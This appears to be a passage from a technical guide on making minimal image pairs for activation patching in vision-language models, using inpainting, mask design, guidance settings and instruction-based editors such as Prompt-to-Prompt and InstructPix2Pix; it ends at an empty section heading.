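# Building minimal image pairs with inpainting and instruction-based image editing

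## What a minimal image pair is and why activation patching needs one

A minimal image pair is two images designed to differ only in the target attribute, the property the researcher wants to change. Researchers use such pairs to study how computer models process images. If only this attribute differs between the two images and the model's answer changes, the attribute must have caused the change. Most pairs start from a photograph, called the source image, which an editing program alters to produce the edited image.

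The source image is a photograph of a street with a parked red car, and the edited image is a copy in which the car is green. The target attribute is the colour of the car. A researcher gives each image, with the question "Is the car red?", to a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes an image and text and produces text. The correct answer is "yes" for the source image and "no" for the edited image.

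*VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for VLMs, allows the images in a pair to differ in one of four aspects: an object, an attribute of an object, the number of objects, or their spatial relation. Everything else stays "unchanged as much as possible". *MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same four categories and requires a single "atomic" variation. *VisMin*'s definition includes "as much as possible" because changing one attribute can require changes elsewhere in the image. For example, if an edit turns a red car green, the car's reflection on wet tarmac must also turn green for the picture to stay consistent. "One attribute" is therefore best read as referring to the scene rather than the pixels, with the reflection counted as part of the car's colour.

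Both benchmarks test visual perception, for instance by having a model match two captions to two images. A slight change in the shade of the road rarely affects this task, because the same caption still fits. Activation patching is more sensitive to such changes because it works with the numbers inside the model, which depend on the road as well as the car.

### How an image becomes visual tokens

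LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that many interpretability studies use, shows where those numbers come from. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) built it from an image encoder (CLIP), a language model (Vicuna) and a small two-layer network that connects them. The encoder cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives the 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. The encoder computes one vector for each patch, and the connecting network converts it into a visual token, a vector in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the 576 visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence.

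A car ten patches wide and five patches high takes up about 50 of the 576 tokens. The information about the car may not be confined to those 50, because every patch exchanges information with every other inside the encoder. Neo, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) by replacing selected visual tokens with an average token, which erases their particular content. In their photographs, the object covered about 2 to 4 per cent of the image. Replacing the object's own tokens, 12.6 on average, made LLaVA-1.5 omit the object from its description in 33 per cent of the cases where it had previously named it. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well raised this to 72 per cent. The figure was only 5 per cent when they replaced "register tokens", background tokens with unusually large values that might hold a summary of the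 whole image.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same reliance on object tokens in three VLMs. These experiments concern which object is present and where, so they only indirectly support the idea that a car's colour is represented mainly at the car's tokens. The jump from 33 to 72 per cent suggests that information about an object spreads into the tokens around it. An edit confined to the car's outline can therefore still change the tokens of the kerb beside it.

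### Activation patching step by step

Erasing a token removes everything it holds: the car, its shape, its colour. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher copies internal states from one run of a model into another and watches which of them change the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs, which look like this for the red car:

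1. **Clean run.** The model receives the source image with the question "Is the car red?" and answers "yes". The researcher saves the internal states, that is, the vectors at each layer and each token position.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model receives the edited image with the same question and answers "no".
3. **Patched run.** The model receives the edited image again, but at one point, say layer 12 at the car's tokens, the researcher overwrites its states with those from the clean run. The remaining layers carry on from there.

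If the answer changes back to "yes", the copied states carried information about the colour that later layers use. The researcher repeats the patched run for other layers and positions to map where that information is at each stage.

A plain yes or no is too coarse for such a map, so researchers look at logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word. The logit difference is here the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Zhang and Nanda normalise it as follows:

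score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run. The score is then 5.6 / 7, or 0.8, so the patch restored four fifths of what the edit removed. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original behaviour. A negative score means the copied state pushed the model further towards "no".

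Zhang and Nanda advise against using probabilities instead of logits, although probabilities are easier to read. If a component raises the scores of both answers equally, its effect cancels out in the logit difference, as it should, because the component has nothing to do with the colour. Probabilities also can't fall below zero. In one of their experiments, the corrupted run gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and the measurement missed a component already known to work against the correct answer.

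The formula becomes unreliable when the model gives the same answer to both images, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. This is a practical worry with yes/no questions, since Liu and colleagues note that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to them. One remedy is to filter the pairs first. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps only pairs where the model answers correctly on both images.

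Researchers can also copy states from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Copying clean states into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted states into the clean run tests whether the clean states were necessary. If the colour reaches the output by two routes and either is enough, restoring one route brings back the "yes", but corrupting one changes nothing. A researcher who tried only the corruption would wrongly conclude that neither route matters. If the model needs both routes, restoring one does not bring back the "yes", but corrupting one removes it. A minimal pair suits both directions because each of its images is an ordinary input with a definite answer.

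### Why the choice of corruption matters

Patching finds the parts of a model that handle the difference between two inputs, but not the parts that handle only what the inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching between it and "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while patching between it and its Italian translation shows where the model keeps track of the language. Likewise, pairing the image of the red car with a copy in which the car is green isolates colour, whereas pairing it with a photograph of another street would mix colour with every other difference.

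For text, researchers get narrow differences by symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones that occupy the same number of tokens. For example, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" changes the right answer from Paris to Rome. The equal length keeps the remaining words in the same positions, so a state copied from one run lands at the matching position in the other.

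Images have no words to swap, so early work used Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve and applied to the model's internal version of the image until the answer fails. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) did this to all 577 patch embeddings of BLIP, an earlier VLM. The study used questions about colour because BLIP answered 80 per cent of those correctly, compared with 3 per cent of counting questions. Restoring clean states helped appreciably only in the last of the twelve layers that process the question and in the last three of those that produce the answer. The study left open whether BLIP makes no use of the image before these final layers or whether they override weaker effects from earlier ones.

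Zhang and Nanda object to noise on more general grounds. Such inputs don't occur in training, so they may disrupt the model's usual computation. In that case, a patch measures how a component behaves in a model that is already malfunctioning. Their evidence comes from text. When they traced how GPT-2 XL, an older language model, recalls facts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with token replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

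A closer look at the smaller GPT-2 suggested why. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads, components that move information between positions, copy the right name into the answer. On normal sentences, these heads directed 0.58 of their attention to that name. After token replacement they behaved the same way, but with the two names exchanged. Under noise they divided their attention almost evenly between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the components that steer these heads recovered the answer completely after token replacement (a logit difference of 1.04), but only about half of it under noise (0.49).

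Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peaks. They explicitly do not claim that results from noise are illusory, although later work on images has cited them as if they had shown this. They tested only text models with at most six billion parameters, so the case against noise in images rests partly on analogy.

A second drawback of noise is that it wipes out the car, the street and the colour together, so the patching result concerns all visual information. That may be what a researcher wants. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still adds enough noise to every visual token to reduce accuracy to chance, to find the components through which visual information passes. But the method is too broad for a question about colour alone. It is also sensitive to the strength of the noise,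 as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, because a model can recover the correct answer when the noise is slightly weaker.

### Where image pairs come from

The visual equivalent of replacing a token requires a second image that looks natural and differs from the first in only one thing, with everything else in the same place. Researchers have tried to get such images from photo collections, computer graphics and photo editing.

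The easiest method is to search a labelled collection for two photographs whose labels differ in one word. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) pair a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass, for example. Both images are real, but only the rest of the label stays fixed. The lawn, light, camera angle and pose all vary, which is why Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, prefer local edits. Retrieved pairs also lack the token-by-token alignment of equal-length text prompts. If token 200 covers the bonnet of the red car in one photograph and a shop window in the other, copying its state from the first to the second replaces information about the window with information about the car.

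For questions about left and right, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* uses the shortcut of mirroring photographs horizontally, which swaps the two answers and keeps every object in the scene. However, mirroring also moves nearly everything to a different token, and it doesn't work for questions such as what colour a car is.

Computer graphics offer the strictest control. A program draws the scene from a list of objects, positions and materials, so a researcher can change one entry from red to green and draw it again. The geometry and camera stay exactly the same, and the program can recalculate the reflection on the road. CLEVR-Change, a synthetic benchmark that Mu and colleagues discuss, isolates colour, shape and position in this way. The drawback is that the images are less realistic. Awal and colleagues object that benchmarks built from graphics engines or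 purely synthetic images show simple scenes, and a model may process a few shapes on a plain surface differently from a crowded street.

Edited photographs show a real, cluttered scene with a change in one place. The viewpoint and layout stay the same, so the tokens stay aligned. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) comes close to the red-car design. It patches between images with an altered colour and their standard counterparts, and flips the answers of VLMs in its case studies. How much else stays fixed depends on the editor, and editors fail often enough that every edited pair needs checking. Awal and colleagues discarded 75 per cent of their synthesised images in automatic filtering alone. Mu and colleagues, using a 2026 editor, discarded about 12.5 per cent automatically and roughly 15 per cent of the remainder after human inspection. The two projects used different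 filters, so the difference in discard rates is only a rough sign of progress.

### How latent diffusion produces an image

Many of these editors are latent diffusion models, including SDXL, which Awal and colleagues used to change objects and attributes. To train a diffusion model, a program mixes an image with random noise in a known proportion, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats this until an image remains. Starting from different random noise produces a different image.

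Running every step on full-size pixels would be slow, so latent diffusion adds an autoencoder (VAE), a network whose first half compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and whose second half decodes the grid back into pixels. In the original Stable Diffusion, an openly released model of this type, an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four values each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The denoising happens entirely on this grid. Compression discards some fine detail, so the autoencoder slightly alters a photograph even if nobody has edited it.

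Text enters through a second network, which turns a prompt such as "a green car" into vectors that the denoising network consults at every step. To make the prompt count for more, the program usually computes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the gap between them:

guided prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

At w = 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values of w make the image follow the prompt more closely. The formula applies to every cell of the grid, including those that cover the road and the houses, so it does not restrict "green" to the car. A prompt that differs by one word can produce a different street even from the same random start.

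## Replacing a masked region: inpainting and object swaps

In inpainting, the researcher marks part of a photograph with a mask, a map of the pixels that may change, and the generator produces new content only there. In the street scene, the mask covers the parked car, so the word "green" doesn't affect the houses and the kerb, which come from the source image.

A typical edit goes through six steps:

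1. A detector, a network that locates objects, receives the word "car" and returns a box around the car.
2. A segmentation model turns the box into an outline. A common choice is SAM (Segment Anything Model), which takes a box or a click and returns the pixels that belong to the object.
3. The program widens the outline by a few pixels, so that no rim of red paint survives around the new car.
4. The autoencoder encodes the photograph into its small grid, and the program shrinks the mask to the size of that grid.
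5. The diffusion model denoises the masked region with the prompt "a green car", while the rest of the grid stays tied to the source image.
6. The autoencoder decodes the finished grid into pixels.

A mistake in the first two steps carries through to the end. If a second red car stands further down the street, the detector may box the wrong one. *ReFlex* (2025) makes a mask without a detector. When the prompt changes from "photo of a red car" to "photo of a blue car", *ReFlex* measures how strongly the generator links each part of the image to the word "car", and turns the areas with the strongest links into a mask. This requires a caption for the source image.

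Methods differ mainly in how they hold the surroundings fixed during the fifth step.

### Blending the source image back in

Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski (2022), in *Blended Latent Diffusion*, adapted an ordinary text-to-image model to masked editing without any further training. The program first adds noise to the encoded photograph. At each step the model makes the whole grid slightly cleaner, following the prompt. Meanwhile the program takes the original encoded photograph, adds noise to the same level, and combines the two grids:

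z(t−1) = m × z_edit + (1 − m) × z_source

Here z_edit is the grid that the model has just denoised, z_source is the noised photograph, and m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Each step replaces the model's version of the street with the original. The two parts may not fit together at first, but the next denoising step works on the whole grid and smooths the join. At the last step no noise remains, so the cells outside the mask equal those of the encoded photograph, though decoding still alters the pixels a little. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) adapts this method to produce altered images that explain a classifier's decisions.

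Anyone who copies the blending formula from a paper should check whether the mask marks the pixels to keep or the pixels to replace. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) uses m for the pixels to keep. Inverting the mask by mistake would preserve the red car and replace the street around it.

*RePaint* applies the same blending directly to pixels, without a text prompt. In its tests, plain blending filled a masked-out part of a dog with fur that had the right texture but made no sense as part of a dog. Lugmayr and colleagues explain that the program adds noise to the known pixels without taking into account what the model has generated next to them. The model adjusts the image to reconcile the two parts, but the next blend reintroduces the mismatch, and later steps allow only ever smaller corrections.

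Their remedy is to repeatedly add a little noise to the blended image and denoise it again, so that the model has several chances to fit the new content to its surroundings. The benefit levelled off at about ten repetitions, which make the process take roughly ten times as long. Even so, Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, proved that RePaint retains a bias that keeps it from recovering the true image. Their proof covers a simplified linear model, so it does not show how large the bias is in a photograph.

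Blending in the compressed grid causes a further problem. The formula treats each cell as if it held only its own small square of the image. Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, found that a cell in the autoencoder of FLUX, a family of image generators, affects pixels far beyond its square. Cells from two different images therefore interfere with each other when the decoder turns them into pixels. The error was greatest at the edge of the mask and faded slowly on both sides, which shows up as halos and discoloured borders.

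### Training a network to fill the gap

The alternative is to train the denoising network for inpainting, as sd-legacy's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card* describes for Stable Diffusion. The ordinary network takes four input channels, which hold the four values in each cell of the noisy grid. The inpainting version takes five more, four for the encoded photograph with the masked region removed and one for the mask. Its developers trained it for 440,000 additional steps on images with artificial masks, a quarter of which covered the whole picture.

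The extra channels give the network a noise-free image of the surroundings from the first step. With blending, the street is almost entirely noise in the early steps, when the rough shape of the new car is forming. However, the network still produces the whole grid, and nothing in its design forces the area outside the mask to stay the same. Many programs therefore paste the original pixels back afterwards.

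Training on random masks also teaches the network to partly ignore the text, because a mask may cover a patch of wall while the caption describes a dog. If the masks always cover an object, the network learns to put an object into every gap. *A Task is Worth One Word* (Zhuang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with PowerPaint, a version of Stable Diffusion that uses task prompts. These are learned vectors that accompany the ordinary text and indicate what kind of filling the user wants. One of them, P_obj, is trained on boxes around objects and is used to add a new object. P_ctxt is trained on random masks and is used to continue the background, and P_shape is trained on exact outlines and is used to add an object that fits the mask.

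Their comparison on about 10,000 images from the OpenImages collection also shows what training adds over blending. Local FID measures how much the filled regions differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well the result matches the text, so higher is better.

| Method | Local FID, box mask | Local FID, object-shaped mask | CLIP score, box mask | CLIP score, object-shaped mask |
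|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion with blending | 16.75 | 13.94 | 26.79 | 26.47 |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 12.71 | 10.73 | 26.66 | 26.31 |
| PowerPaint | 9.41 | 7.96 | 27.56 | 27.14 |

Training on masks made the filled regions considerably more realistic, but it did not improve the match with the text. PowerPaint improved both.

FLUX.1 Fill is a newer, 12-billion-parameter inpainting model that researchers can download and run. Bradbury and Zhong compared it with step-by-step blending in the standard FLUX model, using photographs where the mask covered more than 15 per cent of the image. FLUX.1 Fill came closer to the reference images on every measure. Its average signal-to-noise ratio was 16.8 decibels, against 13.6 for blending, which corresponds to roughly half the squared pixel error. When they replaced the simple formula with a small network trained to combine the two grids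 correctly, blending caught up on structure and perceived similarity, but not on pixel error (13.9 decibels). The weakness of blending thus comes partly from the formula and partly from using a generator not trained for inpainting.

Black Forest Labs warns in its *FLUX.1-Fill-dev* model card that the model can slightly shift colours in areas it was not asked to fill, and can leave lines at the edge of the filled area when the texture is complex. These flaws may not matter in an advertisement, but in a minimal pair, a colour shift outside the filled area is a second difference between the images.

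### How closely the mask should fit

A mask that closely follows the old object also imposes its outline on the new one. This helps when turning a red car into a green car of the same shape, but replacing a dog with a cat can produce a cat with the dog's legs and muzzle. Zhuang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model that relies only on P_shape, given a square mask and the prompt "a cat", may fill the square with cat fur instead of forming a cat.

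They solved this by widening the outlines at random during training and recording how closely each mask still fitted its object. If α stands for the closeness of the fit, the network receives this mixture of two text representations:

text = (1 − α) × text with P_ctxt + α × text with P_shape

The user can later choose α. A high value makes the object fill the mask, while a low value leaves room for background near the edge.

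A loose mask around the dog leaves room for the cat's shape, but the generator must also repaint the lawn inside the mask, and the new lawn will look plausible but differ from the original. The number of visual tokens affected also rises quickly as the mask grows. For the car of ten by five patches, adding a margin of one patch on every side raises the count from 50 to 84. If the photograph is edited at 512 by 512 pixels and then reduced for LLaVA-1.5, that margin is only about 21 pixels wide in the edited image.

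In the comparison by Zhuang and colleagues, object-shaped masks gave more realistic regions than boxes for every method, but a slightly weaker match with the text. Some of the gain in realism probably arises simply because a tighter mask leaves more of the real photograph in place. The outline may sometimes conflict with the requested object, which would explain the weaker text match.

Each cell of the compressed grid covers 8 by 8 pixels, so a mask can't separate a three-pixel-wide car aerial from the sky beside it. *Efficient Zero-Shot Inpainting with Decoupled Diffusion Guidance* (2025) slightly enlarges the downsampled mask to prevent artefacts at the boundary. If the mask is too thin, the edit may not appear at all. Avrahami and colleagues saw this with prompts such as "green smoke" and "fire", where the right colours emerged in the early steps but blending then removed them.

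Their solution was to start with a wide mask and shrink it as the image took shape. This worked for smoke but still worked poorly for fine detail, such as a green bracelet. To avoid visible seams when inserting objects, *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) similarly uses a widened mask derived from the model's attention in the early steps and the user's mask in the later ones. This suits minimal pairs because the last steps restore the source image everywhere outside the tighter mask.

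A soft mask, with values between 0 and 1 near the edge, may help hide the join, but in the compressed grid it may also add artefacts, and it spreads the edit over more tokens. Differential Diffusion, described in *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), lets the user set the strength of the edit separately for each location. However, an equal blend of two cells does not decode into an even mixture of the two pictures. When Bradbury and Zhong worked out which weights would have given the correct result, more than half of the values required a weight below 0 or above 1.

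### Noise level, guidance, steps and seed

An edit can start from a partly noised photograph instead of pure noise. In Blended Latent Diffusion, the user chooses how much noise to add, and less noise preserves more of the old object. This could help keep the car's shape, but Avrahami and colleagues observed that the early steps set rough colours and rough shapes together. A noise level low enough to preserve the bodywork may also preserve the red, so the researcher has to try several levels.

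If the guidance scale, the w in the guidance formula, is too low, the car may stay reddish or turn grey. If it is too high, the green can become more vivid than any real car paint, which gives a VLM an additional cue. A value that works for one generator may not work for another. *DreamInpainter* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 7.5 with a model based on Stable Diffusion, whereas Black Forest Labs' example for FLUX Fill uses 30. The two numbers aren't comparable, because FLUX Fill was trained to imitate guided predictions in a single pass and takes the scale as an input. Recommendations for FLUX Fill also vary, and the AWS tutorial *Inpainting Images with Black Forest Labs Flux.1-Fill-Dev on Trn1/Trn2* sets the scale to 3.5.

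The number of steps mostly affects quality and running time, and adding more won't fix a badly drawn mask. The AWS tutorial uses 25 steps and Black Forest Labs uses 50. Some methods need far more. *Efficient Zero-Shot Inpainting with Decoupled Diffusion Guidance* reports that PSLD, an older method it used for comparison, needed at least 150 steps for good results.

The random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same seed and settings normally produce the same car again. Another seed gives a different green car, so researchers usually generate several candidates and keep the best. Small changes to the prompt or mask can also alter the result slightly, as Avrahami and colleagues found when they changed the prompt from "beaches" to "a day at the beach" or made the mask larger.

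They also measured how often edits succeeded, using 50 random images with random masks and requesting objects from the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection. An image classifier found the requested object in 29 per cent of all the results. When they generated 24 candidates per image and kept the one CLIP scored as the best match to the prompt, the figure rose to 54 per cent. If every candidate had had an independent 29 per cent chance of success, almost every batch would have contained one. Either the method failed on some images every time, or the ranking often picked the wrong candidate.

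These figures are a poor guide to current models because they date from 2022 and because inserting a random object in a random place is harder than replacing a dog with a cat. Newer comparisons such as Bradbury and Zhong's measure similarity to a reference image, which can't be used to estimate how many usable pairs to expect. The discard rates in Awal's and Mu's projects are more useful for planning, although they also depend on the filters.

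Blended Latent Diffusion automatically ranks candidates by the masked area alone, so it can select a convincing cat that looks wrong on the surrounding lawn. The ranking also doesn't favor the candidate most like the source image. For a minimal pair, the best green car has the same doors, wheels and highlights as the red one, even if another candidate looks more attractive.

### Swapping, adding and removing objects

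In a swap, the new object should stand where the old one stood, at a similar size and in a similar pose. Otherwise the researcher changes the object's location along with its identity, and the tokens no longer correspond. This is difficult with a trained inpainting network because the photograph it receives is missing the masked region. The network can infer the dog's pose only from the outline of the mask or from the prompt, for example "a cat sitting and facing left". The outline of a loose mask gives little information about the pose.

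A text prompt also doesn't specify which cat to draw, so using "a cat" for a hundred pairs produces a hundred different cats. Reference-guided insertion reduces this variation by giving the generator a photograph of the object to insert. Xie and colleagues compare several designs. Paint by Example replaces the text with a CLIP summary of the reference photograph, which captures the kind of object but can lose its details. AnyDoor adds a map of fine edges and textures to recover those details.

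Too much detail causes the opposite failure. When Xie and colleagues gave their model, DreamInpainter, a full set of features from the reference, it copied the object into the masked region. It also tended to ignore the text. Given a photograph of a corgi and the prompt "a smiling corgi", it reproduced the corgi without the smile. They therefore kept only the 24 most distinctive of 1,024 feature vectors, enough to make the animal recognisable without copying it. Copying is a serious fault in a minimal pair because the object's pose and lighting come from another photograph.

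When adding an object, the researcher has no existing object's outline to follow, and has to choose a region where the new object could plausibly stand and a size that fits the perspective. If the mask is twice as high as the neighbouring cars, the model may fill it with a van, or with a car that seems much closer to the camera.

A generator used to remove an object may put another one in its place. Zhuang and colleagues show this in crowded scenes with Adobe Firefly, a commercial editor. They suspect that the network's attention layers copy from the surroundings. In a row of parked cars, the most likely content for an empty space is another car. If the editor adds one, the question "How many cars are there?" has the same answer for both images, and the pair is useless.

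PowerPaint counters this by steering towards background and away from objects at the same time:

prediction = w × prediction with P_ctxt + (1 − w) × prediction with P_obj

At w = 7.5, the program takes 7.5 times the background prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the object prediction. PowerPaint removes the object cleanly in the crowded scenes that Zhuang and colleagues show, but these are selected images, so they don't establish how often it fails.

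### Shadows, reflections and hidden surfaces

The mask preserves everything outside it, including things that should change, such as the object's shadow and reflection. If the mask covers only the car, removing the car leaves its shadow on the road, and an added car may have no shadow. The car's reflection in a shop window can be on the other side of the image, where a mask based on the car's detected outline would miss it. Methods that preserve the background better make this error more certain, because they reproduce the old shadow faithfully.

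Some generators draw shadows inside the mask better than others. Avrahami and colleagues acknowledge that GLIDE, an earlier text-guided editor, sometimes produced better shadows than their method, for instance under a cat. But a generator can only draw a shadow inside the mask, so the researcher has to mask the object's shadow and reflection too, and accept that the generator will also repaint the ground beneath them.

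Hidden surfaces are a different problem, because the photograph doesn't show what was behind the removed car. It may have been a doorway, a bicycle or a plain wall, and the generator fills in something likely. The edited image can look flawless and still include a doorway that was never there, which counts as another difference between the images. Shrinking an object causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because it uncovers a strip of background that the source image doesn't show.

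### The red car and the dog compared

For the red car, the researcher can use a tight mask that covers only the painted bodywork and, if the road is wet, the red reflection. The mask needs widening just enough to catch the red rim. The windows, tyres, lights and number plate stay outside it, which also gives the generator fixed points for the shape of the car. The researcher generates a batch of candidates with different seeds and selects the one whose door lines and highlights match the source image.

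The main risk is that inpainting changes more than the car's colour. The generator has to redraw the panels, and it may move a door handle or smooth out a dent. With a brightly coloured car, ordinary photo software can avoid this by shifting the hue of the masked pixels without changing their brightness. This works less well for white or black cars, which have little hue to shift.

Suppose the source image shows a dog on a lawn, the question is "Is there a dog?", and the edit replaces the dog with a cat. The mask has to cover the whole dog and its shadow, with some room for a different body shape. If the dog covers 30 tokens and the cat only 18, the other 12 now show generated grass. The lead in the owner's hand may end in mid-air, or the generator may attach it to the cat. Even a perfect swap changes the ears, coat and proportions, because these distinguish a cat from a dog.

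The car pair is therefore closer to minimal, because the car's colour can change while its outline, its position and everything behind it stay the same. The dog-to-cat pair is minimal only in the looser sense that *VisMin* uses, where a whole object counts as one aspect of the scene. Patching with this pair can't separate the effect of species from that of size or fur. The researcher can reduce these other differences by choosing a source image with a small black dog lying down and asking for a black cat in the same position.

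## Editing without a mask, from a written instruction

A trained inpainting network doesn't receive the pixels of the masked car, so the door lines it generates may not match the originals. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that this makes inpainting a poor way to change only an object's surface. Their method needs no mask, and neither do the instruction-based editors that followed it. The researcher describes the change in words, and the model determines where to make it.

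### Sharing attention maps between two prompts

Changing the prompt "a red car on a street" to "a green car on a street" can also change the street. Prompt-to-Prompt (Hertz et al.) keeps the layout by reusing part of the computation from the first image when generating the second.

At every denoising step, the network calculates how strongly each word of the prompt should affect each position in the image. For a single word these weights form an attention map, with high values for "car" where the car is taking shape:

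M = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

Q comes from the unfinished image, K comes from the words of the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors. The network then multiplies M by a further set of vectors, V, which also comes from the words. M determines where a word acts, and V determines what it adds there. Prompt-to-Prompt combines the M of one prompt with the V of the other:

1. The program starts both images from the same random noise.
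2. At each step, it runs the network on the first prompt and saves the attention maps.
3. It runs the network on the second prompt, but replaces the maps with the saved ones. "Green" now acts where "red" acted in the first image.
4. After a chosen number of steps it stops replacing the maps, and the second image develops freely.

The layout forms in the early steps, so ending the map sharing early allows an object of a different shape to appear. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" but shared the maps at every step, the result was still a bicycle. A colour change needs no new outline, so it should still work when the maps are shared for longer.

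Shared maps don't confine the edit to one object. When the prompt changed from "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake", the lemons in the background turned into pumpkins too. In a minimal pair this is a second change, though Hertz and colleagues present it as a good result, and it may be one for an illustrator. The maps' low resolution also limits how precise an edit can be, and the method can't move an object.

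Prompt-to-Prompt works best when the model generates both images. To edit a real photograph, the program must first run the denoising process backwards to find noise that would reproduce it. The reproduction was often visibly distorted. Weaker guidance made it more faithful but limited how much the image could be edited. Hertz and colleagues improved the results by deriving a mask from the attention maps, so the user didn't have to draw one, and restoring the original image outside it.

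### Object swaps in bulk: COCO-Counterfactuals

Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, used this technique to produce many pairs in which one object replaces another. They started from 25,014 captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. A language model proposed replacements for each noun, and filters kept captions that were similar to the original but not too close. For example, "toy" replaced "remote" in "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand." This gave 24,508 pairs of captions.

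A single setting for the shared steps doesn't suit every swap, so they generated 100 image pairs for each pair of captions and chose the fraction of shared steps at random, between 10 and 90 per cent. Each image had to match its own caption with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.2. From the pairs that passed, they kept the one with the highest directional similarity:

directional similarity = cos(caption 2 − caption 1, image 2 − image 1)

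Each term is the CLIP vector for that caption or image. The score is high when the images differ in the same direction as the captions. Of the 2.45 million candidate pairs, 17,410 remained. None of the 100 attempts passed for 29 per cent of the caption pairs.

Human annotators then saw each image with both captions and chose the one that fitted better, or "both" or "neither". They chose the intended caption for 79 per cent of the images made from original captions, but only 67 per cent of those made from altered ones. Le and colleagues suspect that the shared attention kept some of the altered images too close to the originals. A pair is useful only if both images are right, and these figures imply that this is true of between 46 and 67 per cent of pairs. That range is a generous estimate for minimal pairs, because the annotators didn't judge whether the child's face or clothes had changed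 along with the toy.

### InstructPix2Pix and its two guidance scales

*Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), a survey, credits *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) as the first study to train a model to edit images from human instructions. Each training example needs a source image, an instruction and a correctly edited image. Such examples were hard to find, so the team generated them. They wrote 700 examples, each with a caption, an instruction and an altered caption, and used them to fine-tune the language model GPT-3, which then produced about 454,000 more. For "photograph of a girl riding a horse", it could supply the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the matching new caption.

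Brooks and colleagues turned the captions into image pairs using Stable Diffusion and a variant of Prompt-to-Prompt. The variant shares the self-attention weights, which link parts of the image to each other, instead of the weights that link the image to words. For each caption pair, they generated 100 image pairs, filtered them with CLIP and kept at most four. Le and colleagues later used the same code, so they probably made their pairs with this variant too.

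The editor itself is Stable Diffusion with extra input channels for the encoded source image. Unlike an inpainting network, it receives the whole photograph, including the red car. During training, the program sometimes withheld the image, the instruction or both, so that the network learned to predict the noise under each condition. An edit combines three of these predictions:

guided prediction = e0 + s_I × (e_I − e0) + s_T × (e_IT − e_I)

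Here e0 is the prediction without image or instruction, e_I is the prediction with only the source image, and e_IT is the prediction with both. The first difference is the source image's contribution, scaled by s_I. The second is what the instruction adds once the network has the image, scaled by s_T. With both scales at 1, the formula reduces to e_IT.

As with ordinary guidance, nothing confines the effect to the car. If the instruction "make the car green" shifts the prediction by 0.2 at the car door and, by accident, by 0.01 at the kerb, then setting s_T = 7.5 increases those shifts to 1.5 and 0.075. A higher s_T makes the car greener but also amplifies any unintended changes elsewhere.

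Raising s_I counteracts this but weakens the edit. Brooks and colleagues held s_T at 7.5, varied s_I from 1.0 to 2.2, and measured how similar the edited image was to the source and how well the change matched the captions. As one score rose, the other fell. The best results usually came with s_T between 5 and 10 and s_I between 1 and 1.5, but they still adjusted the scales for individual images. Someone producing hundreds of pairs would also have to adjust them image by image, or accept some pairs in which the car is still red and others in which the street has changed.

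Without the CLIP filter on its training pairs, the editor preserved less of the source image, which suggests that it had learned to make unrequested changes from pairs that contained them. The editor sometimes changed the image too much or altered areas outside the named object. It also struggled to count objects, move them or swap their positions.

### Editors that take the source image as context

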